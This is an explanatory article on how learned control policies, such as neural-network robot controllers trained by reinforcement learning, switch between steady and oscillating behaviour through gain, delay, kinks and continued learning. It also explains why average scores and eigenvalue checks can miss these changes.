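# How learned control policies switch between steady and oscillating behaviour, and how to test for it

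## Closed loops, equilibria and oscillations

A control policy is a rule that maps what a controller observes to what it does. For example, it may map a joint angle to a motor torque, or a room temperature to a heater setting. A learned policy gets this rule from training rather than from an engineer's equations. It is usually a neural network, and it is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The policy controls a physical or simulated system called the plant. Policy and plant form a closed loop because each action changes the plant, which changes the next observation and so the next action.

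Feedback can bring a system to rest at a target, keep it oscillating indefinitely, or make it wander without a repeating pattern. A small change in how strongly the policy responds, in the delay before its commands take effect, or in the load on the plant can switch the system from one of these behaviours to another. The theory of such changes, nonlinear dynamics, is more than a century old, and most of it also applies to loops that contain a neural network.

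### The loop as one equation

Most learned policies act at regular ticks of a clock. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, treat the trained policy and its environment as a single map that turns the state at one tick into the state at the next:

s(k+1) = f(s(k), π(s(k)))

One example of a closed loop is a robot arm's elbow that has to hold the forearm at a set angle. Time is divided into ticks, perhaps fifty a second, and the state s(k) records how far the elbow is from its target at tick k and how fast it is turning. The policy π takes this state and outputs a torque, π(s(k)). The plant f is the physics of the arm over one tick, which determines the next state, s(k+1), from the current state and the torque. The new state is then fed back into the policy, and the cycle repeats. One such run from a chosen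 starting state is called a rollout.

The equation holds only if s contains everything that affects the future. If the motor responds to commands three ticks late, s must include the last three commands, and if the policy has a memory, s must include its contents. The policy must also be deterministic. Many training methods produce a policy that draws its actions at random, in which case the equation describes a deterministic version of it, such as one that always takes the average action. Under these conditions the initial state determines the entire rollout, so it makes sense to ask where the rollout ends up.

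### Rest, repetition and chaos

An equilibrium, or fixed point, is a state s* that the loop maps to itself, so s* = f(s*, π(s*)). For example, the elbow is at an equilibrium when it rests on its target with just enough torque to carry the forearm's weight. A pendulum has a stable equilibrium hanging down and an unstable one balanced upright. FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior*, a chapter summary from the online companion to a control textbook, defines an equilibrium as stable if runs that start near it stay near it, asymptotically stable if they also converge to it, and unstable if it is not stable. A real arm is always slightly disturbed, so its state soon leaves an unstable equilibrium.

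A limit cycle is an oscillation that the loop sustains by itself. Colombo (2025), in *Notes of Nonlinear Dynamics*, defines it as an isolated periodic orbit, one with no other periodic orbit right next to it. A frictionless pendulum also repeats its motion, but a slightly harder push gives a slightly wider swing that also lasts forever, so its orbits form a continuous family and none of them is a limit cycle. The system itself sets the amplitude and period of a limit cycle. The standard mechanical example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a mass on a spring whose friction is negative at small displacements and positive at large ones. Small swings gain energy and large swings lose it, so every start except exact rest leads to the same motion. In a robot, the motor supplies the energy.

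The FBSwiki summary calls any periodic solution a limit cycle, which would include the frictionless pendulum, while some authors reserve the term for cycles that attract. Colombo's definition allows for cycles that repel. Under the rule x(t+1) = −x(t)³, for example, the points 1 and −1 map to each other and form a cycle. Runs that start closer to zero shrink towards zero, and runs that start further out grow without limit. No run that starts off the cycle settles on it, but the cycle marks the edge of the region from which the system comes to rest.

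That region is a basin of attraction. An attractor is a set of states, such as a stable equilibrium or a stable limit cycle, that draws in all nearby runs, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. A closed loop can have several attractors, each with its own basin. For a policy that should reach a goal, Nasir and Zenati expect a single dominant basin around that goal. Any other strong attractor points to a trap, which is a state or repeating cycle of states where the agent can get stuck permanently.

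Chaos is bounded motion that never repeats and in which tiny differences between starting points grow until the runs are unrelated. The tent map is a simple example. Its state is one number between 0 and 1; the rule doubles the number if it is at most one half, and otherwise doubles its distance from 1. Each step doubles the gap between two nearby runs, and the fold in the middle keeps both runs inside the interval. A difference of one thousandth grows to the size of the whole interval in about ten steps. Colombo also gives a theorem relevant to learned policies: a smooth continuous-time system with only two state variables cannot be chaotic. A system that moves in discrete time steps can be chaotic with just one variable, as the tent map shows.

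Quasiperiodic motion combines two or more rhythms whose periods have no common multiple. It never repeats exactly, but runs that start close together do not separate rapidly as they would in chaotic motion.

### How eigenvalues decide local stability

To find out whether an equilibrium is stable, one nudges the state slightly and asks whether the nudge shrinks. Close to s* the loop is almost linear, so a small deviation δ obeys δ(k+1) ≈ J δ(k), where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. For a closed loop it has two parts:

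J = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s)

Here a is the action, and all derivatives are taken at s*. The first part is the plant's own response to the nudge. The second is the response through the policy, which depends on the policy's slope. Two policies that output the same torque at the target can therefore differ in stability, because they respond differently one degree away from it.

The eigenvalues of J are the factors by which deviations in particular directions multiply at each tick. If every eigenvalue has modulus below one, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable; if any has modulus above one, it is unstable. In continuous time, where the equations give rates of change, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The two tests agree because a deviation that evolves as e^(λt) multiplies by e^(λΔt) over a tick of length Δt, and that factor has modulus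 below one exactly when the real part of λ is negative. For example, a continuous-time pair −1 ± 10i, sampled every tenth of a second, becomes a discrete-time pair with modulus e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

For example, suppose that at each tick the policy commands a simplified elbow to turn by g times the current error e, and that the elbow completes the turn before the next tick. Then e(k+1) = (1 − g)e(k), and the only eigenvalue is 1 − g. With g = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees becomes 5, then 2.5. With g = 1.8, the eigenvalue is −0.8, and the elbow overshoots every time but still settles, with the error going from 10 to −8 to 6.4. With g = 2.2, the eigenvalue is −1.2, and an error of 1 degree becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and keeps growing in magnitude.

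The error cannot grow forever in a real arm, because motors and policies have limits. If the ordered turn levels off smoothly at 40 degrees, following 40·tanh(2.2e/40), the equilibrium is as unstable as before because the response near the target is unchanged, but large errors get a proportionally weaker correction. A run that starts 1 degree off grows and a run that starts 30 degrees off shrinks, and both end up in a stable limit cycle around the unstable equilibrium, jumping between about +10 and −10 degrees. For any positive g below 2, there is no cycle and every run settles at zero.

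The value g = 2 is a bifurcation, a parameter value at which the kind of long-run behaviour changes. The type of bifurcation depends on where the eigenvalue leaves the unit circle. In the elbow it passes through −1, and an orbit that repeats every two ticks appears. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) lists this as the flip or period-doubling bifurcation. In a saddle-node bifurcation, an eigenvalue reaches +1, and two equilibria collide and vanish. In the remaining case, a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses together. This is a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation in a sampled system, and its continuous-time counterpart is the Hopf bifurcation. Complex eigenvalues make a deviation rotate as it shrinks or grows, so a joint with angle and speed in its state oscillates. With a modulus of 0.95 and an angle of 0.3 radians, the deviation completes a turn in about 21 ticks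 and loses two thirds of its amplitude. With a modulus of 1.01 and the same angle, its amplitude grows by about 23 per cent each turn.

Cycles, like equilibria, can bifurcate. Colombo simulates a damped mass on a stiffening spring under a periodic push. The motion repeats with every push when the push has amplitude 400, but only with every second push when the amplitude is 450.

The eigenvalue test has two gaps. It is inconclusive when an eigenvalue sits exactly on the boundary. For example, ẋ = −x³ and ẋ = x³(1 − x) both have eigenvalue zero at the origin, but the origin attracts every starting point in the first system and repels nearby points in the second. (A network with kinks in its activation functions can cause a similar difficulty, since J does not exist at a kink.) More seriously, the test is local, so a stable equilibrium passes whether its basin is tiny or huge.

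### The largest Lyapunov exponent

Eigenvalues at an equilibrium describe one point. The largest Lyapunov exponent extends the same idea to a whole rollout, by asking how fast two runs with almost identical starts separate on average. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a run s and a slightly displaced run ŝ as

λ₁ = lim (t→∞) lim (ŝ₀→s₀) (1/t) ln( |s_t − ŝ_t| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| )

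The initial gap has to shrink to zero before the time goes to infinity. In a bounded system a gap of fixed size soon runs out of room to grow, and the average would come out as zero even in chaos. The sign of λ₁ depends on the regime, and for cycles it also depends on how one keeps time:

| Regime | Long-run motion | λ₁ in continuous time | λ₁ in a sampled loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | rest at a stable equilibrium | negative | negative |
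| Periodic | a stable limit cycle | zero | negative if the cycle takes a whole number of ticks; typically zero if it never lines up with them |
| Chaotic | bounded, never repeating | positive | positive |

At a stable equilibrium, the exponent is equivalent to the eigenvalue test. In continuous time, it equals the largest real part of the eigenvalues. In the elbow with g = 0.5, the gap halves at each tick, so the exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69 per tick.

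A limit cycle has a zero Lyapunov exponent because a small shift along the cycle neither grows nor shrinks over time. If two identical arms follow the same cycle and one starts a moment ahead, it stays ahead by the same amount of time. Colombo states the general theorem that, in continuous time, any bounded orbit that does not tend to an equilibrium has at least one zero exponent. On a stable cycle the other exponents are normally negative, so zero is the largest.

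In a sampled loop, two copies of the elbow that jumps between +10 and −10 degrees cannot be a fraction of a tick apart on the cycle. Near the cycle, each tick multiplies small gaps between the copies by about 0.64, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is about −0.44 even though the elbow keeps oscillating. A negative exponent in a sampled loop therefore rules out chaos but not oscillation.

In a chaotic system, the largest Lyapunov exponent limits how far ahead the state can be predicted. The Lorenz system, three equations simplified from a model of fluid convection, has exponents of about 0.906, 0 and −14.57. A small error grows by a factor of e in about 1.1 time units, the reciprocal of the largest exponent, and by a factor of several thousand in ten time units.

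A positive exponent indicates chaos only if the motion stays bounded. Under ẋ = x, nearby runs separate exponentially, but they all go to infinity. Young and Pugeault distinguish the cases by the sum of the exponents, which is the rate at which a small volume of states grows. They class a system with a positive largest exponent as chaotic if the sum is negative and unstable if it is positive. This rule is reasonable for damped mechanical systems but doesn't hold in general. The tent map is chaotic and never leaves its interval, but its only exponent is ln 2, so the rule would class it as unstable. Checking directly that the rollouts stay bounded is safer. Their scheme also has no category for limit cycles and counts a largest exponent of zero or below as stable, so it could class a shaking arm as stable.

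### Static tests, and oscillation as goal or fault

Much testing of learned policies is static, meaning it is done under fixed conditions. An average score is the mean reward over rollouts from a fixed set of starting states. An open-loop evaluation checks the policy's outputs on recorded situations, such as a log of human driving, that its actions cannot change. An equilibrium check computes the eigenvalues of J at the target and confirms that they lie inside the unit circle. Any of these tests can give a good result for a loop that oscillates or is about to, because none tracks the long-run motion as conditions change.

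Whether an oscillation is a fault depends on the task. The simulated benchmark tasks in Young and Pugeault's study include balancing a pole on a cart, where the reward is high for keeping the system at a fixed place, and making a two-legged figure walk. A sustained swing is a fault in the cart task, but the walker has to oscillate because a gait is a repeating motion. If it converges to an equilibrium, it is standing still or has fallen. An ordinary on-off thermostat makes the room temperature cycle by a degree or so by design, which is acceptable even though the cycling is not the goal.

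The word "unstable" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that a particular equilibrium repels nearby states, that the state grows without bound, or that the machine moves in an unwanted way. Colombo calls the stability of a nonlinear system as a whole meaningless, because one system can have several equilibria that differ in stability. The elbow with g = 2.2 has an unstable equilibrium and a stable limit cycle, and its error stays bounded. This loop fails if the task is to hold a cup, but works correctly if the task is to wave.

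## How gain, delay and continued learning turn a steady loop into an oscillating one

The simplified elbow, whose correction levels off at 40 degrees, has a shorter equation if x measures its error in suitable units:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·tanh(x(k))

The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens towards 1 for large x, much as a motor's output levels off near its limit. The number g is the strength of the policy's response multiplied by the length of a tick. If the policy commands a speed of 60·tanh(x) units per second and acts 50 times a second, then g = 60/50 = 1.2. On a slower computer that runs at 25 ticks a second, the same policy has g = 2.4.

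The threshold is g = 2, as before. Below it, the correction g·tanh(x) for a positive error x is smaller than 2x, so each new error is smaller in magnitude than the last. In the cycle of period two, the error alternates between x and −x, so 2x = g·tanh(x), which has a nonzero solution only if g exceeds 2. The policy therefore settles when it runs on the fast computer and oscillates when it runs on the slow one, although the network weights are identical.

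### One tick of delay

Suppose the policy sees each error one tick late:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·tanh(x(k−1))

Near zero, tanh(x) is close to x, so the trial solution x(k) = z^k gives z² − z + g = 0, whose roots are the loop's eigenvalues. Up to g = 1/4 the roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so small errors decay without oscillating. Above 1/4 they are a complex pair with product g, so each has modulus √g, and small errors oscillate as they decay until the modulus reaches 1 at g = 1. The roots are then (1 ± i√3)/2, at angles of ±60 degrees, so a small deviation repeats every six ticks. Compared with the same loop without delay, one tick of delay halves the gain at which sustained oscillation begins, from 2 to 1, and triples the period at onset, from two ticks to six.

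The delay also changes the type of bifurcation. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016), a study of two coupled tanh neurons in discrete time, tests for a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation in a system with two state variables by checking that the Jacobian has determinant 1 and a trace between −2 and 2. The delayed loop has determinant g and trace 1, so it meets this condition at g = 1. A flip bifurcation would require g = −2.

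If x(k+1), x(k) and x(k−1) are all equal, the equation reduces to g·tanh(x) = 0, so the only equilibrium remains x = 0 for any positive g. Nelson and Crofts (2026) write in *Exploring Neural Dynamics with Time Delays* that, in delay equations generally, the delay drops out of the condition for an equilibrium and affects only its stability. The policy outputs exactly zero on target at both g = 0.98 and g = 1.02, but the equilibrium is stable only at g = 0.98.

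Tuning for speed makes the loss of margin worse. Without delay, the gain that removes a small error fastest is g = 1, which takes a single tick and is well below the limit of 2. One tick of latency puts the same policy exactly on the threshold, and the fastest gain for the delayed loop is only 1/4. A search that takes uncertainty into account can also end up at a threshold. Medvedeva, Franci and Castaños (2025), in *Formalizing Neuromorphic Control Systems A General Proposal and A Rhythmic Case Study*, analysed a controller that keeps a pendulum swinging with short bursts of torque and adjusts their length according to whether the last swing was too small or too large. The closed loop has a Hopf-like bifurcation in discrete time, and the settings that minimise the error in their robust optimisation lie exactly at that bifurcation.

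### Longer delays

For a delay of d ticks, the characteristic equation is z^(d+1) − z^d + g = 0. It has a solution on the unit circle, z = e^(iω), when ω = π/(2d+1) and g = 2·sin(ω/2). The period at onset, 2π/ω, is therefore 4d + 2 ticks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proved the same formula for g in *PipeMare* for another feedback loop, the training of a neural network on pipelined hardware, where each weight update uses a gradient computed from weights that are several updates old.

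| Delay (ticks) | Largest stable g | Period at onset (ticks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 |

In the simulation of the simplest case, with an effective gain of 0.2, a delay of ten updates made the weights diverge, which matches the prediction in the last row. The system is linear, so nothing limited their growth. At fifty ticks a second, a loop with three ticks of latency would start to oscillate at about 3.6 cycles a second.

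For long delays, the loop stays steady only if gain times delay is below π/2, and the oscillation at onset takes about four delays to repeat. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, derives this limit in continuous time for a population whose members weigh the benefit of breaking a rule against punishment by an institution that reacts late. Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network. Agents that reacted at once to the latest alarm signal were fully stable without delay, but 96 per cent of their runs showed large swings once the delay reached eight steps. Agents with a fixed policy never showed such swings, because they do not respond to the signal and so there is no feedback loop. Agents that learned from accumulated punishments showed them in 66 per cent of runs at a delay of twenty steps, but only about 42 per cent of their runs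 were stable even without delay.

The product rule applies to plants that hold their position when the policy does nothing. A plant that returns to rest by itself tolerates more delay at the same gain. Nelson and Crofts model two groups of neurons whose activity decays naturally. Each mode of disturbance obeys λ + 1 = η·e^(−λτ), where η is the strength of the feedback relative to the decay and τ is the delay. An oscillation can start only where λ = iω, which requires ω² = η² − 1. If η lies between −1 and 1, no real ω satisfies this, so the loop does not oscillate at any delay. With η = −2, the loop tolerates a delay of about 1.2 decay times.

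A system that falls over without control is the hardest case, because too little gain also fails. *Bifurcation Analysis of Systems with Delays* (Krauskopf and Sieber, 2020) analyses an inverted pendulum on a cart, with a delayed force that depends on the angle and the angular velocity, each multiplied by its own gain. Time is in units of √(L/gravity), where L is the pendulum's length. With a delay of 0.35 units and a velocity gain of 1.5, the upright position is stable only for angle gains between 1 and about 3.6. Below 1 the force is too weak to hold the pendulum up, and above about 3.6 a Hopf bifurcation starts an oscillation. A longer delay narrows the range of workable gains, which shrinks to a single point at a delay of √2 units. No pair of gains works for longer delays. This limit is about 0.45 seconds for a one-metre pendulum and about 0.14 seconds for a ten-centimetre one.

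### Why the oscillation stays bounded

Above the threshold, the deviation in the delayed tanh loop stays bounded, although linear theory predicts that it grows forever. In this loop, x moves by less than g per tick. After x crosses zero from below, the policy pushes it up for one more tick, because it is still responding to the old negative error, and then pushes it down. The peak therefore stays below 2g.

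The size of the oscillation follows from how much tanh weakens a wave of a given amplitude. For small x, tanh(x) ≈ x − x³/3, and the cube of a sine wave contains three quarters of that wave plus a faster one. A sine wave of amplitude A thus passes through tanh multiplied by about 1 − A²/4. The oscillation neither grows nor shrinks when the effective gain g(1 − A²/4) equals the threshold value of 1, which gives

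A ≈ 2√(1 − 1/g)

At g = 1.02 the amplitude is 0.28, and the loop has an exact cycle of 0.28, 0.14, −0.14, −0.28, −0.14 and 0.14, which can be checked by putting these values into the equation. Because of the square root, the amplitude rises steeply at first and is already 0.2 at one per cent above the threshold. The oscillation develops slowly, though. At g = 1.02 a deviation grows by only one per cent per tick, so a deviation of 0.001 takes over 500 ticks to reach full size, and a short record can look steady.

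Engineers call this calculation the describing-function method. It works here because the motion close to the threshold is nearly a sine wave. In *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017) stress that the method has no strict mathematical justification in general, and that it can predict oscillations that do not exist and miss real ones.

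Saturation also fails to contain some loops, because the plant's error can keep growing even when the policy is at its limit. Suppose the plant amplifies its own error by ten per cent per tick, so that x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) − g·tanh(x(k)). Once |x| exceeds about 10g, the plant adds more error per tick than the policy can remove. For the inverted pendulum, Krauskopf and Sieber find a region just past the Hopf bifurcation where the pendulum rocks evenly from side to side and the cart stays under control. Further past the bifurcation, the swing becomes lopsided, the average force is no longer zero, and the cart accelerates away in one direction.

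A limit on how fast an actuator can move, rather than how far, leaves small, gentle commands unchanged. In large swings, though, the actuator falls behind, which acts like extra delay. Andrievsky and colleagues describe this lag as the main factor behind pilot-involved oscillations, in which the interaction between a pilot and an aircraft produces growing swings. Their models contain limit cycles that they call hidden because the cycles' basins do not touch any equilibrium, so a simulation that starts close to an equilibrium will never find them. An effective gain or delay that gets worse with amplitude makes the onset of oscillation abrupt.

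### Gradual and abrupt onset

In the tanh loop the oscillation starts at zero size and grows continuously with g, which is called a supercritical onset. Close to the threshold, the oscillation does little harm. Itkin proves that his delayed loop has a supercritical onset for every sigmoid response in the family he considers, and Krauskopf and Sieber compute the same for the pendulum along the whole boundary where oscillation begins. Whether an onset is supercritical depends on the second and third derivatives of the loop at the equilibrium, and therefore on how the policy's response curve bends there, so it can't be determined from the eigenvalues.

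Suppose the response near the target is x + x³/3, so that it steepens as the error x grows, then levels off at larger errors. The effective gain in the delayed loop for a wave of amplitude A is then g(1 + A²/4). At g = 0.98 the equilibrium is stable, but a wave with an amplitude above about 0.29 has an effective gain greater than 1 and grows. The onset of oscillation is subcritical, meaning that an unstable cycle surrounds the stable equilibrium while g is still below the threshold of 1. This cycle marks the edge of the equilibrium's basin of attraction.

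A standard equation for the amplitude r of an oscillation shows the whole picture:

dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵

Here μ is the distance past the threshold, the cubic term makes larger oscillations grow faster, and the last term represents the saturation that eventually stops their growth. The amplitude is constant at r = 0 and where r² = (1 ± √(1 + 4μ))/2. At μ = −0.1, the second condition gives r = 0.34 and r = 0.94. A disturbance below 0.34 dies out, and a larger one grows until the loop settles into a cycle of amplitude 0.94. The loop passes the eigenvalue test at this setting, but the test doesn't measure the 0.34 limit. As μ rises towards zero, the limit shrinks roughly as √(−μ), so at μ = −0.01 a disturbance of just over 0.1 is enough to start a sustained oscillation.

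The result is hysteresis, meaning that the loop's regime depends on its history as well as its present settings. Suppose an operator raises μ slowly from −0.3 and nothing disturbs the loop. It stays at rest until μ passes zero, then jumps to an oscillation with an amplitude of about 1. If the operator then lowers μ, the oscillation continues past zero until μ = −0.25, where the stable and unstable cycles meet at an amplitude of 0.71 and vanish, and the loop drops back to rest. Between −0.25 and 0, both regimes are possible. A robot arm with such a loop could be steady when it leaves the workshop, start to shake while carrying a heavy load, and keep shaking after putting the load down.

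Delay can stabilise a motion as well as destabilise it. Ordinary runs never settle on the unstable cycle, but *Time-delayed feedback control of unstable periodic orbits near a subcritical Hopf bifurcation* (2010) proves that a suitably chosen feedback with a delay makes the cycle stable close to the bifurcation.

A gap between the settings where oscillation starts and stops can come from the sweep itself, so it doesn't prove that the onset is subcritical. *Dynamic bifurcations*, a review of systems whose parameters drift slowly, describes how a smooth loop stays near its equilibrium for a while after that equilibrium becomes unstable. If μ rises at a steady rate from −0.1, a small deviation shrinks until μ reaches zero, then grows, and by symmetry regains its original size only at μ = +0.1. Starting the sweep further below zero lengthens the delay, up to a maximum, and noise shortens it.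 A loop with a gradual onset can therefore seem to jump into oscillation during a sweep. One can tell the two cases apart by holding μ fixed just below the threshold and giving the loop a push.

### Policies with kinks or switches

Everything so far assumes that the policy's response is smooth. Many policies are ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The response of such a network is made of straight pieces that join at kinks. Other policies jump from one command to another.

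If the equilibrium lies inside a linear piece of the policy, the eigenvalue test works as usual, but the policy lacks the curvature that keeps an oscillation small just above the threshold. For example, two ReLU units can build a policy that outputs x when x is between −1 and 1, and a constant ±1 outside that range. In the loop without delay, its threshold is again g = 2. Just above that, a small disturbance grows past the kinks at ±1, and the loop settles into alternating between values slightly beyond +1 and −1. At g = 2.02, the tanh loop oscillates with an amplitude of 0.17 and this one with an amplitude of at least 1. The onset is abrupt, but there is no hysteresis, since every run below g = 2 still settles.

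If a parameter change moves the equilibrium across a kink, the eigenvalues can jump from stable to unstable values without passing through the stability boundary. *Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (Simpson, 2019) catalogues this and other ways in which a system with two state variables can begin to oscillate at a kink, switch or impact. Suppose the eigenvalues are −0.1 ± i on one side of the kink and 0.05 ± i on the other. A large orbit spends about half of each turn on each side. The first half multiplies its size by e^(−0.1π) ≈ 0.73 and the second by e^(0.05π) ≈ 1.17, so it shrinks by about 15 per cent per turn. When the equilibrium moves to the unstable side, small deviations grow and large ones shrink, and a stable cycle appears between them. If the second side were unstable enough for the product of the two factors to exceed one, the cycle would be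 unstable and would exist before the equilibrium crossed the kink, as in a subcritical Hopf bifurcation.

The amplitude of such a cycle grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold, because the distance from the equilibrium to the kink is the only length that sets the scale in a piecewise-linear system. Sixteen of Simpson's twenty cases follow this linear law, and only three follow the square-root law of the Hopf bifurcation. In seven cases the period shrinks to zero at onset, so the oscillation starts as very fast chatter. One example is a policy that always commands full speed in one direction or the other and receives the error τ seconds late. Any delay makes this policy oscillate, and because it overshoots for τ seconds in each direction, its amplitude and its period, 4τ, are both proportional to the delay.

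Simpson suggests that experimenters could use these laws to rule out models of an observed oscillation. But a square-root law would not prove that the loop is smooth. Kowalczyk (2018), in *A novel route to a Hopf-bifurcation scenario in switched systems*, studied a model of human balance that applies no control while the sway stays within a dead zone. When the rule for switching the control on also gives a small weight to the sway's velocity, small stable cycles appear, and their size grows as the square root of that weight. In his simulations, a short delay in the switching decision gave a matching onset.

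The catalogue covers continuous time and two state variables. Simpson warns that with more variables, the usual reduction to two dimensions may not exist for a system with kinks, and chaos can appear at the same point as the oscillation. The twenty cases are therefore an incomplete guide to what can happen with a ReLU policy on a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds.

### Controllers that keep learning

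A policy that goes on learning after deployment adds a second feedback loop, because its weights shape the motion and the motion supplies the data that change the weights. Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, analysed a small example of such a system. The plant has one state variable between −2 and 2, and without control it drifts away from zero:

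x(n+1) = 1.05x(n) + 0.15x(n)³ + u(n) + noise

The control u has a fixed part, −0.25x, which lowers the slope at zero to 0.8. Its learned part, a weighted sum of 1, x, x² and x³, is meant to cancel the cubic term. At every tick, the learner updates the four weights by gradient descent on the squared error, with step size δ. It averages the gradient over the distribution of states, which the simulations approximate with at least a hundred copies of the plant under one shared controller.

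Close to the correct weights, each independent direction of weight error multiplies by 1 − δλ per tick, where λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of the features. This is the elbow without delay again, with δλ in place of g. The first direction to fail is the one with the largest eigenvalue, at

δ = 2/λmax

The constant feature contributes an average product of exactly 1, so λmax is at least 1 and the threshold cannot exceed 2. In the low-noise simulation, the threshold was 2.00. The table of delays also applies here because it came from a learning rule of the same form. If the gradients arrived one tick late, the permitted step would halve.

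Below the threshold, at δ = 1.85, the weights overshot and alternated before settling. For δ between 2.00 and about 2.19, they kept alternating with period two, but the state stayed within about 0.08 of zero, so the oscillation would have been hard to notice from the plant alone. Above δ = 2.19, the state spread over the entire range from −2 to 2. The multiplier leaves the unit circle through −1, but Galatolo and Lippi note that proving a flip bifurcation would require further conditions.

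Between δ = 2.00 and 2.19, a shift in the learner's weight on x keeps the oscillation bounded, a different mechanism from the saturation of tanh. The weight on the constant feature flips sign at every tick, which pushes the average state back and forth. This motion causes the learner to shift its weight on x, to −0.056 at δ = 2.05 and −0.166 at δ = 2.18. The shift lowers the effective gain of the learning loop enough to stop the growth, but it also reduces the stability margin of the plant's own loop, whose slope is 0.8 minus that weight. At a weight of −0.2 the slope reaches 1, and the plant no longer returns to zero. Until then, the controller would pass an eigenvalue test with its weights frozen, with a slope of about 0.97 at δ = 2.18. The spread over the whole range is partly a product of the model, which folds the state back at ±2. The state of a real plant without such limits could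 go further.

Large steps are useful because some weights are slow to learn, although a step of 2 may seem unrealistic. A good controller keeps the state near zero, where x² and x³ hardly vary, so the data contain little information about their weights. With a noise level of 0.1, the smallest eigenvalue was about 0.00013. At δ = 0.1, the error in the slowest direction took about 78,000 ticks to shrink by a factor of e. A larger step would speed up learning in this worst-excited direction, which determines the total learning time, but the best-excited direction limits how large the step can be.

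Galatolo and Lippi also show that a change of gain at deployment can destabilise the target without causing any oscillation. They trained the learned part alongside a stronger fixed part, −0.80x, but kept the target slope at 0.8, so the learner cancelled some of the strong feedback along with the cubic term. When the fixed part dropped to −0.25x, the slope at zero became 1.26. The eigenvalue had left the unit circle through +1, and the state moved to two new resting places near +1.42 and −1.42. Changing only the noise level, from 0.10 to 0.18, did not have this effect. When learning continued with a small step of δ = 0.04, the weights adjusted and the state returned to near zero.

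## Why average scores, logged data and equilibrium checks miss a change of regime

An average score, a comparison with logged data and an eigenvalue check each reduce a closed loop to a few numbers. These numbers can stay the same or improve while the loop starts to oscillate under some operating conditions.

### Average scores

Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, trained a policy on a simulated task that they say a simple linear controller can also do. A robot moves a peg to a set position on a surface and presses down with a set force. The surface's stiffness (from 1 to 31), its shape and the two targets vary between episodes. The policy is a small tanh network that receives the current and accumulated error and acts 500 times a second. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning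 algorithm. The penalty at each step was the size of the error plus half the size of the change in command, so training already discouraged jerky commands.

Training episodes lasted 8 seconds, about four times as long as the peg needs to get close to its target, and test episodes lasted 16. Every 1,000 training episodes, from episode 4,000 to episode 9,000, Song and colleagues ran 8,000 test trajectories and measured the average error over the last five steps of each. The learning curve looked stable, with a return of about −100. But the share of trajectories that ended with an error above 0.2 rose from 0.06 per cent (about 5 trajectories) at episode 5,000 to 0.14 per cent (about 11) at episode 6,000 and 0.85 per cent (about 68) at episode 9,000. Only the first increase could be chance. Among trajectories with an error above 0.4, most were oscillating, a fair number were drifting away from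 the target, and a few were almost still in the wrong place. Five random seeds gave similar results.

Failures this rare barely change the average return. An extra error of 0.2 at each of the 4,000 steps in a training episode lowers that episode's return by 800. If this happens in 0.85 per cent of episodes, the average return falls by about 7, from −100 to −107, which is hard to spot on a noisy learning curve.

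The training score can also miss the drift because the policy only has to hold the peg near the target for 8 seconds to earn its reward. A flexible network can do that even if the loop's true equilibrium is somewhere else. After 8 seconds the peg moves towards that equilibrium, but this doesn't lower the training score. A short test can miss slowly growing oscillations in the same way.

(The paper twice equates 0.01 per cent with 8 trajectories out of 8,000, which is really 0.1 per cent. For the PPO policy, the count is probably the wrong figure. Only about five trajectories had an error above 0.2 at episode 5,000, so eight could not have had an error above 0.4 in the same test.)

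### Why training can favour an unstable policy

Song and colleagues attribute the oscillations to a mismatch between expected return and the plants' stability thresholds. The expected return is an average over all the plants in training, so it depends on how common each plant is, while each plant's stability threshold does not. The policy with the best average return can therefore be unstable for some plants.

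The peg's own equations show how this can happen. Suppose a simplified policy lowers its position command by g times any excess force, and ignore the accumulated error. At each tick the peg closes a fifth of the gap between its vertical position and the command. A deviation z changes the force by Kz on a surface of stiffness K, and therefore changes the command by −gKz. The next deviation is

z(k+1) = (0.8 − 0.2gK)·z(k)

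The loop is stable as long as the gain g times the surface stiffness K is below 9. The gain must therefore stay below 9 on the softest surface and below 0.29 on the stiffest. With a gain of 0.3, the peg oscillates only on surfaces stiffer than 30, which is one surface in thirty if stiffness is spread evenly. On all surfaces softer than about 13, a higher gain would still speed up the response. If very stiff surfaces became rarer in training, a higher gain could work better on average, but the threshold on each surface would still be 9/K.

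In a second version, Song and colleagues limited how steeply the policy's output could change with its inputs, using a stability condition from contraction theory. The constrained policy had no trajectories with an error above 0.4 at any checkpoint, and its return was slightly better, at about −70.

The constraint also helped outside the training conditions. Song and colleagues changed the robot's response times and the surface shape by up to 50 per cent and the stiffness by up to 100 per cent, then tested both policies from episode 5,000. Most trajectories of the ordinary policy missed the required accuracy, with force errors of up to about 2.5. The constrained policy remained accurate in almost every trial, with force errors of around 0.14 in the exceptions, even though its limits came from a model with the original values. The ordinary policy from the same episode had almost no failures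 under training conditions, so its good score there was a poor guide to how close it was to failing.

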